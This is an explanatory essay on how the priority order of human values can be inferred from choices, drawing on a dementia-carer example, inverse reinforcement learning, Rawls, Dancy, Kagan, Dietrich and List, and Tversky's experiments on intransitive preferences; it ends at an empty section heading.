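# Inferring the Priority Order of Human Values from Choices When Some Values Matter Only in Certain Contexts

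## What does it mean for one value to take priority over another?

A priority ordering of values is a ranking in which a lower value counts only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. Philosophers and economists also call it a lexical or lexicographic ordering, after the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words that share the first. A value here is anything a person treats as worth protecting or promoting, such as safety, autonomy or saving time. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), the main features of values include that each person orders them by importance and that they influence action when they are relevant in the context.

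Together, these two features make it hard to infer a person's ranking of values from their choices. A person's highest-ranked value can be irrelevant to most of the choices they make in a year.

### Ranking and weighing

Under a priority ordering, the option that is better on the highest-ranked value wins, and the next value matters only if the options tie. For two goods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* states that the bundle $(a_1, a_2)$ beats $(b_1, b_2)$ if $a_1 > b_1$, or if $a_1 = b_1$ and $a_2 > b_2$. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) extends this rule to any number of values. One option wins if it scores higher at some rank and the two score equally at every rank above. The size of that advantage doesn't matter, and no advantage at lower ranks can outweigh it.

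In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) used this rule to place a principle of equal liberty ahead of the principle governing economic and social inequalities, partly because a ranking removes the need to balance principles against each other. But he admitted that such an order seems to offend against moderation and good judgment, and that in general it "cannot be strictly correct", though it might be an illuminating approximation under special conditions. He also saw that the top principle has to be one that people can satisfy. If maximising total welfare came first, there would always be more welfare to pursue, and the principles ranked below it would never apply.

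The main alternative is to weigh values using trade-off weights, which are numbers that let enough of one value make up for a loss of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the example of choosing a design for a new building, where cost, sustainability, aesthetics and fire safety all matter. One scores each design on each aspect, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. The weights can vary. Rawls describes someone who cares about both equality and total satisfaction, and who demands a larger gain in satisfaction for each further loss of equality as equality runs low.

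There is some middle ground between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports two terms from the philosopher James Griffin. One value "trumps" another when any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. "Discontinuity" is weaker, and means that *enough* of one value outranks any amount of the other. For example, someone might accept small risks for convenience but refuse a large risk for any amount of convenience.

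Thresholds and conditional orderings bring priority orderings closer to how people might use them. A threshold is the smallest difference on a value that the chooser treats as a difference, so two options that differ only slightly in safety can count as tied on safety. A conditional ordering is a priority ordering whose ranks change with the context, meaning the features of the situation that are the same whichever option the person chooses.

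### A carer with three values

Suppose a carer for a patient with dementia ranks the patient's safety (S) above the patient's autonomy (A), and autonomy above saving time (T).

For *Navigating new pathways*, Lillekroken, Hessevaagbakke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 care staff at two Norwegian dementia villages, which are fenced settlements with gardens, a shop and a café where residents can move about freely. Staff wanted residents to go out and enjoy the place, but also had to keep them from wandering somewhere dangerous. One resident who found the reception door locked told a staff member that the village was a prison. Staff were also short of time, and a carer could be alone in a unit with six residents while having to handle breakfast, shopping, laundry and cleaning.

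The ranking of S over A over T is stipulated, and real carers may rank these values differently. In *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making*, relatives of nursing-home residents complained that staff gave autonomy too much weight. One could not understand why staff let a resident refuse food in the evening, given that her blood sugar was very low the next morning.

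A value is *decisive* in a given choice if removing it from the carer's ranking, with everything else unchanged, would lead the carer to choose differently. If the carer would still choose the same option, the value is *inert* in that choice. These terms describe the value's effect on a particular choice, not how much the carer cares about it.

Now take three choices.

On an ordinary morning, the patient wants to dress herself, which takes her twenty minutes. The carer could do it in five. Both options are equally safe, so the carer moves down the ranking to autonomy and lets her dress herself. Autonomy is decisive because, without it, the carer would have gone from safety to saving time and dressed her. Safety is inert because removing a tied value changes nothing. Saving time gave the carer a good reason to step in, but it is also inert because autonomy had already settled the choice.

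The next morning the fire alarm is ringing and there is smoke in the corridor. The carer has the same two options as before, but in this context letting the patient dress herself is dangerous. The carer pulls a coat over her nightclothes and takes her out. Safety (S) decided the choice, and the other two values had no effect on it. Without S in the ranking, autonomy would have come first and the carer would have waited.

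In the afternoon the patient asks to go down by the lift, which is also safer for her than the stairs, and quicker. The carer takes the lift. This choice serves the patient's wishes, her safety and speed, but all three values are inert because removing any one of them would leave two that still favour the lift.

| Choice | Better for S | Better for A | Better for T | The carer's choice | Decisive value | Rankings that fit the choice |
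|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | tie | she dresses herself | carer dresses her | she dresses herself | A | S>A>T, A>S>T, A>T>S |
| Fire alarm | carer dresses her | she dresses herself | carer dresses her | carer dresses her | S | S>A>T, S>T>A, T>S>A, T>A>S |
| Lift or stairs | lift | lift | lift | lift | none | all six |

The last column shows what an observer can learn, assuming the observer knows the three values, can see how each option scores on them, and is right that the carer follows a fixed ranking. Three values can be ranked in six orders, and the lift rules out none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this a conflict-free case, because no two values favor different options, so the ranking doesn't affect the choice. A choice gives information about a ranking only when values conflict, and then only about the conflicting values.

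The ordinary morning rules out the three rankings that place saving time above autonomy, but safety could still rank first, second or last. A thousand more mornings like it would leave the same three rankings, which imply different choices in the fire. A carer who ranks A>S>T or A>T>S would wait for the patient to finish her buttons despite the smoke, while a carer who ranks S>A>T would not.

The fire alone does not settle the ranking, since a carer who cared only about saving time would have done the same thing. Combined with the ordinary morning, it leaves only one possible ranking, S>A>T. Two conflicts are enough here because of which values they set against each other, and no number of poorly selected conflicts would identify the ranking.

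This all assumes that the carer ranks values, but a carer who weighs them could have made the same three choices. Suppose this carer treats the patient's dressing herself as worth thirty minutes of working time, and getting her out of the smoke as worth a thousand. On the ordinary morning, autonomy outweighs the fifteen minutes lost. In the fire, getting her out far outweighs autonomy. The two carers would choose differently on a slow morning, when the patient needs forty-five minutes to dress. Waiting would take forty minutes longer than helping, so the carer who weighs would help, while the carer who ranks would still wait.

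### From choices to a reward function

Researchers who infer what people want from what they do mostly use a framework built around a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number. The framework does not rank values. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function is easy to write down for chess. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right numbers for scrambling an egg or clearing a table are far from obvious.

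Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting the reward function from optimal behaviour. Economists had been working on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, mainly to predict how people would respond to a new tax or policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes recommended using these estimates were 16 to 24 per cent better by the project's measure of global route quality.

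The purpose of the reward function determines how much of a person's values it has to capture. Much IRL research aims at imitation, and a machine that only has to copy the carer on ordinary mornings can do so with a reward function that leaves out safety. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning from human behaviour a function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system could pursue those things more capably than they do. Such a system would also need a function that leads to the right choice in the fire.

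People are also inconsistent. The carer may let the patient dress herself on nine mornings and lose patience on the tenth, and a model in which people always pick the option with the higher reward would declare that record impossible. The usual remedy is the logistic choice model, which goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden. If $r(x)$ and $r(y)$ are the rewards of two options, the probability of choosing $x$ is

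$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently the chooser picks the better option. At $\alpha = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit the choice of the better option approaches certainty. For any positive $\alpha$ in between, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows. With $\alpha = 1$, an option that is better by one unit of reward is chosen about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by three units is chosen about 95 per cent of the time.

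When choices have later consequences, the same idea applies to the total reward expected from an action, written $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of each action is then proportional to $e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$. Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax or Boltzmann policy, and Pitis, in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

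The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. For Hüyük and colleagues, it may reflect one person's inconsistency, or disagreement within a group whose choices the observer has pooled. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. On that reading, the patient's choice on the tenth morning was not a mistake, since the patient may have slept badly and wanted the help.

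To fit the model, we compute the probability that a candidate reward function gives to each observed choice and multiply these probabilities together. A candidate that gives the full set of choices a higher probability explains the choices better. *Showing versus Doing* describes the Bayesian version, in which the observer starts by treating all candidate reward functions as equally likely and updates on each action.

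One property of the formula matters a great deal for hidden priorities. Only the *difference* between the two rewards appears in it. If the carer lets the patient dress herself on nine mornings out of ten, the observer can work out that $\alpha$ times the difference is the logarithm of nine, or about 2.2, and can work out nothing else. Suppose now that the reward is a weighted sum of the carer's three values, which already swaps the ranking for weights:

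$$r(x) = w_S\,S(x) + w_A\,A(x) + w_T\,T(x)$$

On an ordinary morning the two options are equally safe, so the safety term is the same in both rewards and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The observer's data would have exactly the same probability whether the weight on safety, $w_S$, were zero or a million. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when enough data of a given kind would determine it. The weight on safety is not identifiable from ordinary mornings, however many the observer sees.

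## How can a value be inert in one situation and decisive in another?

A value that someone holds can fail to affect a choice in eight ways. One is a tie, as on the ordinary mornings, when the carer's options are equally safe. Five of the eight leave the carer's ranking of safety, autonomy and saving time unchanged. The other three make it less clear that the carer has one fixed ranking, or that the carer's choices follow it.

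### Inert under a fixed ranking

The carer's earlier choices covered three of the five. On the ordinary morning, the options tied on safety. In the fire, safety settled the choice before autonomy came up. In the third case, every value favoured the lift, so safety was inert. A carer who says "I took the lift because it was safer" is still telling the truth, because safety was a sufficient reason for taking it, though not the only one.

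A value can also be inert because there is already enough of it. Suppose the carer accepts any outing with less than a one in a thousand chance of injury. The patient wants to walk in the fenced garden by herself, and the carer puts the risk at one in five thousand. Going with her would be safer, but the carer lets her go alone. When ice on the path raises the risk to one in two hundred, safety becomes decisive and the carer goes with her. Rawls included this condition in his definition of a lexical order, in which a principle comes into play only once the earlier ones are "either fully met or do not apply".

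A value can also be inert because the options differ on it by less than a threshold. Suppose the patient likes to drink from a china cup. A plastic beaker would be safer, since china can break and cut her, but the difference is so small that the carer treats the two as equally safe and gives her the cup. This can happen even when neither option is safe enough. If two icy routes to the doctor's are both far too dangerous, a carer with a threshold will still treat them as tied when one is only slightly worse.

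Thresholds keep the ranking of values fixed but can make choices inconsistent. Suppose a carer ranks a patient's safety above her preference for hot baths, but treats the added risk from half a degree as too small to count. Between two temperatures half a degree apart, the carer picks the hotter one because the patient prefers it. Between the coolest and the hottest, the carer picks the coolest because the difference in risk is now large enough to count. No single list of temperatures from best to worst fits all these choices, even though the ranking of values and the threshold stayed the same.

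### Three more mornings

Three more mornings illustrate the remaining mechanisms. On each, the patient wants to dress herself, both options are equally safe, and helping her would save fifteen minutes. The carer now dresses her each time, whereas before the carer let her dress herself.

On the first of these mornings she is delirious with a fever. She says she wants to dress herself, but she gives the same answer when the carer asks if she is thirsty. The carer decides the words don't express a wish, so autonomy favours neither option. Autonomy bears on the choice only when she is lucid, much as distance from a stove matters only while the stove is hot.

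A few days later a colleague calls in sick and the carer is alone with six residents who all need breakfast. On mornings like this the carer uses a conditional ordering that puts saving time above autonomy.

Suppose the phone keeps ringing one morning, and the carer dresses the patient out of habit, remembering only at the last button that the patient likes to do it herself. The carer's values and their ranks haven't changed, but autonomy didn't come to mind in time. Psychologists have run experiments on whether bringing a value to mind changes what people do.

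| Why the value is inert | Value and case | What would make it decisive | Compatible with one fixed ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options tie on it | safety, ordinary morning | smoke in the corridor | yes |
| There is already enough of it | safety, garden walk | ice on the path | yes |
| The difference is below the threshold | safety, china cup | a badly chipped cup | yes |
| A higher value has settled the choice | autonomy, fire | a false alarm | yes |
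| Other values favour the same option | safety, lift | the patient asks for the stairs | yes |
| A background condition is missing | autonomy, delirium | the fever passes | depends how we describe the value |
| The ranking has changed | autonomy, short-staffed morning | a colleague arrives | no |
| The carer didn't think of it | autonomy, ringing phone | someone reminds the carer | yes, but the choice doesn't follow it |

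An observer who records only the options and the choices would write down the same thing on all three mornings.

### Rawls on when liberty comes first

Rawls's ranking of liberty above economic advantage is a well-known example of a priority that holds only in some contexts. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) gives a list of basic liberties, including freedom of thought, liberty of conscience and the political liberties, "an absolute weight" against reasons of public good. A government may not deny a group the vote on the grounds that the group might block policies needed for growth. It may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, although it may regulate all of them. Rules of order, for example, stop people in a debate from all speaking at once without restricting what anyone can argue for.

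But he wrote that this priority "is not required under all conditions". He assumed that it was required under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning social circumstances that would let people establish these liberties effectively and exercise them fully if the political will existed. Whether conditions are favourable depends on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of wealth, which "need not be especially high". A rich country whose rulers dislike free speech still meets the conditions, because they don't depend on whether the political will exists.

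One can read this as a conditional ordering, in which liberty is one good among others until conditions are favourable enough, and then comes first. Rawls did have a conception of justice without the ranking, which Taylor (2014) describes as lumping together all the social primary goods (all-purpose means such as liberties and income).

The other reading ranks liberty first throughout. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that a society can deny the equal liberties only when this is necessary to change "the quality of civilization" so that everyone can enjoy them in due course. A poor society that restricts a liberty would then do so for the sake of liberty. People's interest in liberty "may not always appear to be controlling", because they need certain material and social conditions before they can realise it. Once those conditions are in place, the interest governs their choices, and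 those choices reveal its rank.

These readings differ on what a poor society may do. Suppose a government could make its people richer by censoring newspapers, but the extra wealth would not make the press free any sooner. The conditional ordering could permit the censorship, while the fixed ordering would forbid it. But if every restriction an observer sees both raises incomes and funds the courts that a free society will need, the observer can't tell which ordering the government holds.

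### Dancy's holism

On either reading of Rawls, liberty always counts in favour of an option. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, by contrast, holds that what counts as a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. This view is called holism about reasons. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that it is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither.

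Holists have names for the features of context that change whether a value counts, or how much. An audience that will enjoy the joke is an enabler, because without one, the humour would be no reason to tell the joke. Offensiveness can be a defeater, which stops the humour from counting. An overly sombre mood can be an intensifier, which makes the humour count for more.

Defeating a reason is different from outweighing it. In the fire, autonomy gave the carer a reason to wait, but safety outranked it. During the delirium, autonomy would have given the carer no reason to wait even if no other value had been at stake.

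Holism is a claim about what is possible, so a holist can accept that certain considerations never in fact change their force or direction. Weak particularism, a more moderate view that Cullity and Holton (2002) discuss in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, holds that some considerations change direction with context while others never do. A carer who fits this view might treat the patient's pain as a reason to act in every context, and the patient's stated wishes as a reason only in some.

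Anyone trying to infer values mainly needs to know whether these changes follow rules. Dancy thinks that holism undermines the search for moral principles. His critics answer that reasons, enablers and defeaters might all follow patterns that one could write down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action whenever it is consistent with his supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise. This view is holist but still states a rule. McKeever and Ridge go further and argue that people could reliably judge new cases only if there were a finite number of possible reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters that affected them in regular ways. Others reply that people gain knowledge in many areas without such principles.

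An observer needs at least some of this regularity to predict what the carer will do. If the patient's wishes count whenever she is lucid and never when she is delirious, a few mornings of each kind would be enough to learn the pattern. But if no pattern carried over from one case to the next, watching more mornings would not improve the observer's predictions.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

A dispute about killing and letting die raised another form of the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

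Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the inference because it assumes that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan pointed out that one could construct another, equally well-matched pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If the method were valid, it would prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't. He also asked why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply.

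The weighted sum from the previous section makes the assumption that Kagan attacks. Autonomy contributes $w_A(A(x) - A(y))$ to the difference between two options, whatever else is true of the situation. To represent the delirious morning, we could multiply that term by a number $c$, which is 1 when the patient is lucid and 0 when she is not:

$$r(x) = w_S\,S(x) + c\,w_A\,A(x) + w_T\,T(x)$$

The weight $w_A$ is the same on both mornings, but during the delirium the formula multiplies it by zero. An observer who saw only delirious mornings and fitted the plain sum would conclude that the carer puts little weight on autonomy, and would mispredict the carer's choices on lucid mornings.

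A value can be inert in a choice even if the plain sum is correct, because a value that is outweighed still makes its full contribution to the total. For the carer who weighs, forty minutes of lost time outweighed autonomy on the slow morning, though autonomy counted as much as ever. Kagan's objection needs cases in which the contribution itself changes. Frances Kamm defends this possibility as the Principle of Contextual Interaction, which says that a property can behave differently in different contexts.

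### Saving the fixed ranking with a finer description

A natural reply to Dancy and Kagan is that they describe the value too coarsely. Perhaps the carer has always valued following the patient's lucid requests, rather than all her requests. On the delirious morning, the two options then tie on that value. The missing background condition produces an ordinary tie, and the ranking stays fixed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends this kind of revision. Suppose someone thinks that all they ultimately want is to be rich and to be famous, but then notices that the value they place on being both isn't the sum of the values they place on each. Schwarz advises them to conclude that they care about something more specific, or that they also care about not being both.

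Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how far such revisions can go. He discusses a view associated with Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown argues that a sum can express even this view if we correct the usual way of adding, which counts some things twice. If the value of $X$ and $Y$ together were always $v(X) + v(Y)$, we could let $Y$ be $X$ itself and get $v(X) = 2v(X)$, so everything would have a value of zero. The correct rule adds to $v(X)$ only the value of the part of $Y$ that doesn't overlap with $X$. With this correction, additivity places almost no limit on how someone values complete situations.

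In the carer's case, if we count only autonomy, we can say that the patient dressing herself while lucid is worth 3. The other three situations (lucid but dressed by the carer, delirious and dressing herself, delirious and dressed by the carer) are worth 0. Adding a value for "lucid" to a value for "dresses herself" cannot give these totals. We can get them by adding up values for the situations that each one rules out. We assign −2 to ruling out the best situation and 1 to ruling out any of the others. The best situation rules out the other three, so it is worth 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each of the others rules out the best one and two more, so it is worth −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

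It is hard to believe that anyone cares about these parts, even though their values add up correctly. Schwarz accepts that we could, as a last resort, treat complete situations as the only things with ultimate value, but he thinks that most people's values break down into something simpler. Philosophers who include the context in the reason face a related worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Price. If a reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason may hardly ever occur twice, so an observer could not learn much from a value like that.

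The reply makes the fixed ranking impossible to refute only if we split values finely enough. Suppose a carer either waits or helps on each of five mornings, three lucid and two delirious, and the two options are always equally safe. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible records of the carer's choices. With the three values we began with, a fixed ranking allows only two of them, since the carer must wait every time or help every time. If we split autonomy into wishes expressed when lucid and wishes expressed when delirious, four records fit. If we give each morning its own value, such as "dressing herself on Tuesday", all 32 fit, so no behaviour could count against the fixed ranking.

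Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, prove that their theory can explain every possible pattern of choices if a modeller may use properties as specific as "this option in this context". The standard economic theory, in which people choose the option they most prefer, has the same weakness. We can relabel every option with the context in which it appears, so that no option appears twice and no two choices can conflict. Both theories can be refuted only once someone has specified which differences between situations may count.

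Splitting autonomy into two values, according to whether the patient is lucid, passes this test because it also predicts choices other than those on the mornings that prompted it. It implies that the carer will disregard what a delirious patient says about lunch or the radio when following her wishes would take longer. If the carer takes the time to find her favourite station, the description is wrong.

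The carer's priorities may also be the same in both situations once we describe the values more precisely. On the short-staffed morning, the fifteen minutes the carer saved went to five other hungry people. Perhaps this carer has always ranked feeding the residents above one resident's autonomy, and has never ranked saving time above either. We could check by watching whether the carer respects the resident's autonomy when doing so uses fifteen minutes that would otherwise go on a coffee break.

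### Dietrich and List's model of reason-based choice

Dietrich and List offer a model that allows for context without giving up a fixed ranking. In their account, people don't respond to every property of an option. A shopper may notice that a yoghurt is low-fat and ignore whether the producer made it sustainably. The model attributes two things to a chooser:

- a *motivational salience function* $M$, which gives for each context $K$ the set $M(K)$ of properties that motivate the person there;
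- a *fundamental preference relation*, which ranks bundles of properties and is the same in every context.

If $P(x,K)$ is the set of all the properties under consideration that option $x$ has in context $K$, the person perceives the option as the overlap between that set and the motivating properties:

$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

The person then chooses the option whose perceived bundle ranks highest. $M$ must assign the same motivating properties to any two contexts with the same context properties, so a modeller who claims that someone's motivation changed has to identify something in the situation that also changed.

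Their example is a guest called William choosing from a fruit basket at a dinner party. He thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. He ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and among polite choices he prefers a bigger fruit, so his priority ordering puts politeness first and size second. The basket holds two small apples and one big banana. William perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, and takes an apple. Then someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell of chocolate makes William lose his inhibitions, so politeness drops out of $M(K)$, and he perceives the apples as {small} and the banana as {big}. He takes the banana. His ranking never changed, but politeness decided his first choice and had no effect on his second.

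Dietrich and List call this *context-variance*, because the context affects which properties motivate the person. They distinguish it from *context-relatedness*, where the motivating properties themselves involve the context. Politeness is context-related, since whether an apple is a polite choice depends on what else is in the basket. Inequality may be too. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Derek Parfit's claim that inequality doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises merely from adding extra people, so that its relevance depends on which outcomes we are comparing.

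Either sort of explanation can often fit the same choices. On the short-staffed morning, autonomy may no longer be among the properties that motivate the carer. Or the carer may still be motivated by autonomy, but have a fixed preference for speed over self-dressing whenever staff are short. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what the carer chooses on a short-staffed morning when the patient could dress herself as fast as the carer could dress her. The carer would let the patient dress herself if autonomy still mattered, and would be indifferent if it didn't.

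When a person's choices fit several explanations, Dietrich and List suggest preferring explanations with few motivating properties that change little between contexts. They would also use what people say about their reasons, or measurements of their brain responses. They suspect that people may be better at reporting which properties motivate them than what in the situation made those properties matter. As far as possible, they would count a property as motivating only if it makes an observable difference to the person's choices.

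That last rule guards against the invented values of the previous section, but it also removes values that are real but inert. Applied to a record of ordinary mornings, it implies that the carer cares about autonomy and time but not safety. Dietrich and List's "courageous" method of predicting choices in new contexts ignores any feature of the context that has not altered the person's motivation before. Smoke never altered the carer's motivation in this record, so the method predicts that in the fire the carer will wait for the patient to do up her buttons. Dietrich and List prove that the method is accurate if the explanation of the observed choices still holds in the new context, but here it does not. Their two more cautious methods avoid this error by making no prediction about the fire, because no morning in the record had smoke.

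## Do people's choices follow priority orderings?

Some people's choices fit a priority ordering closely, but trade-off weights often fit the same choices about as well. Psychologists have looked for choices that weights can't explain, especially cycles, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Marketing researchers have fitted both models to the same people and compared the predictions. Most of this work concerns gambles and products, where features such as price or the chance of winning take the place of the carer's values, and there is less evidence on moral values.

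### How thresholds produce cycles

A strict priority ordering never produces a cycle, but one with a threshold can, as in the earlier bath temperature example. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. He gave the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but who knows that test scores are unreliable and so ignores differences of three IQ points or less.

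Suppose this employer has three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 120 | 6 |
| Beth | 123 | 4 |
| Carla | 126 | 2 |

Ann and Beth are only three points apart, so the employer treats them as equally bright and picks Ann for her experience. Beth beats Carla in the same way. But Carla is six points ahead of Ann, which is enough to count, so Carla beats Ann and the choices form a cycle.

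Trade-off weights can't reproduce a pattern where someone picks Ann over Beth, Beth over Carla, and Carla over Ann, because if Ann's total score is higher than Beth's and Beth's is higher than Carla's, Ann's must be higher than Carla's. Adding random error through the logistic choice model doesn't help, because the option with the higher reward is still chosen more than half the time. No reward function in that model fits someone who usually makes these three choices.

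### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed five gambles to bring out such cycles. Each offered a chance to win a fixed sum and otherwise paid nothing. Across the five, the payoff rose from $4.00 to $5.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning fell from 11/24 to 7/24 in steps of 1/24. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore a one-step difference in chance and take the larger payoff, but to take the better chance when two gambles were far apart.

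He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction he had predicted, and for five of them a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their underlying preferences had no cycle. One participant chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 gamble 14 times out of 20, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 gamble 12 times, but chose $5.00 over $4.00 only 3 times. Another explained that he chose by payoff when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they weren't. When asked whether this could lead to cycles, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

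In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed a similar screening. Tversky used their initial choices to estimate how large a difference in ability had to be before it affected each person's choices, then created new applicants based on those thresholds. About 31 per cent of all sets of three applicants produced a cycle. The threshold rule predicted 30 per cent, while a model without underlying cycles predicted 20 per cent, because inconsistent choices sometimes form cycles by chance. None of the participants had noticed their cycles. One participant thought he must have made a mistake when he was shown his, but when he heard the threshold rule he called it a reasonable way to choose.

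These experiments show that people can choose this way, which is all Tversky set out to show. They provide little evidence about how many people do, because he selected participants who showed the pattern. He also told those in the second experiment that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which nearly amounts to telling them the rule.

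A side experiment gives a better idea of how common the pattern is. Of 36 new students who each attended one session, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. A threshold would explain the drop, because larger steps are harder to ignore.

### What cycles can and cannot show

Later researchers questioned whether Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) wrote in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his conclusion was still in dispute, since his statistical tests left no room for true preference orders that differed from one participant to the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and held that there was still no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences.

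A person who changes their mind can look like a person with cyclic preferences. Suppose someone always has a consistent ranking, but the ranking varies from day to day. The rankings ABC, BCA, and CAB each occur a third of the time. This person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

This is hard to exclude using the data from Tversky's participant. Someone who prefers $5.00 to $4.50 on 70 per cent of occasions, and $4.50 to $4.00 on 60 per cent, must hold both preferences on at least 30 per cent of them. On those occasions a consistent list also puts $5.00 above $4.00. So the participant should have chosen $5.00 over $4.00 at least 6 times in 20, but did so 3 times. With twenty choices per pair, that shortfall could be chance.

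Even an undoubted cycle wouldn't prove that someone ranks the features. Tversky himself described a way of weighing that produces cycles. The chooser compares two options one feature at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Option $x$ beats option $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0$$

where $u_i(x_i)$ is how good $x$ is on feature $i$, and the function $\phi_i$ sets how much a difference of a given size counts.

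Suppose our employer counts each year of experience as 6 and squares any IQ difference. Ann's two extra years are worth 12 against Beth's IQ advantage of 9, so Ann beats Beth, and Beth beats Carla by the same margin. But Carla beats Ann, because her six-point IQ advantage is worth 36 and Ann's four extra years are worth only 24. The choices form the same cycle as before, even though the employer doesn't rank the two features or ignore any difference. Tversky proved that when options have three or more features, this model excludes cycles only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. The threshold rule is an extreme case, in which $\phi_i$ is zero for small differences.

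Cycles can also have other causes. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a paradox in probability, in which the first lottery will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Someone who always takes the lottery that will probably pay more would cycle without using any threshold. Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on random error and still found that a cycle was the most common pattern of preference for some of these lotteries.

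### The priority heuristic

The best-known proposal that people rank the features of gambles came in 2006 from Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*. Their heuristic has three steps, which *Beyond the Surface* states for gambles with two possible payoffs:

1. If the minimum payoffs differ by more than 10 per cent of the maximum payoff, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
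2. Otherwise, if the probabilities of the minimum payoffs differ by more than 0.1, take the gamble that is less likely to pay its minimum.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum payoff.

This is a priority ordering with thresholds, and it never weighs a payoff against a probability. It still predicts several familiar patterns, including the purchase of lottery tickets. A person might choose between $5 for certain and a one in a thousand chance of $5,000. The minimum payoffs differ by $5, far below the $500 threshold, and their probabilities, 1 and 0.999, are also too close to decide the choice. The third step then favours the ticket.

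The heuristic also predicts Tversky's cycles. All his gambles pay nothing when the player loses, so the heuristic's first step never decides between them. Gambles one or two places apart in order of probability differ by less than 0.1 in the chance of winning, so the heuristic predicts a choice of the larger payoff. Those three or four places apart differ by more than 0.1, so it predicts a choice of the better chance. These predictions match the majority choices of the participant described above in all ten pairs of gambles.

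That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tversky had selected this participant for choosing in roughly this way, and Birnbaum (2010) describes the heuristic as a threshold rule with extra features chosen to reproduce certain earlier data. In three new tests of the whole family of threshold priority rules, Birnbaum found few people whose choices fitted any of them, and very few who showed the cycles that the priority heuristic predicts. The most common patterns were those predicted by his own model, which attaches weights to the possible payoffs, with parameters taken from previous research rather than fitted to the new choices. He concluded that threshold priority rules do not describe risky decisions well.

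The difficulty of a choice may matter as well. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that in easy problems, simple rules that do make trade-offs predicted people's choices well. But people seldom seem to calculate when making these choices. In an earlier study of what people say while choosing, they made remarks such as that $900 is a lot more than $125.

### Laptops and smartphones

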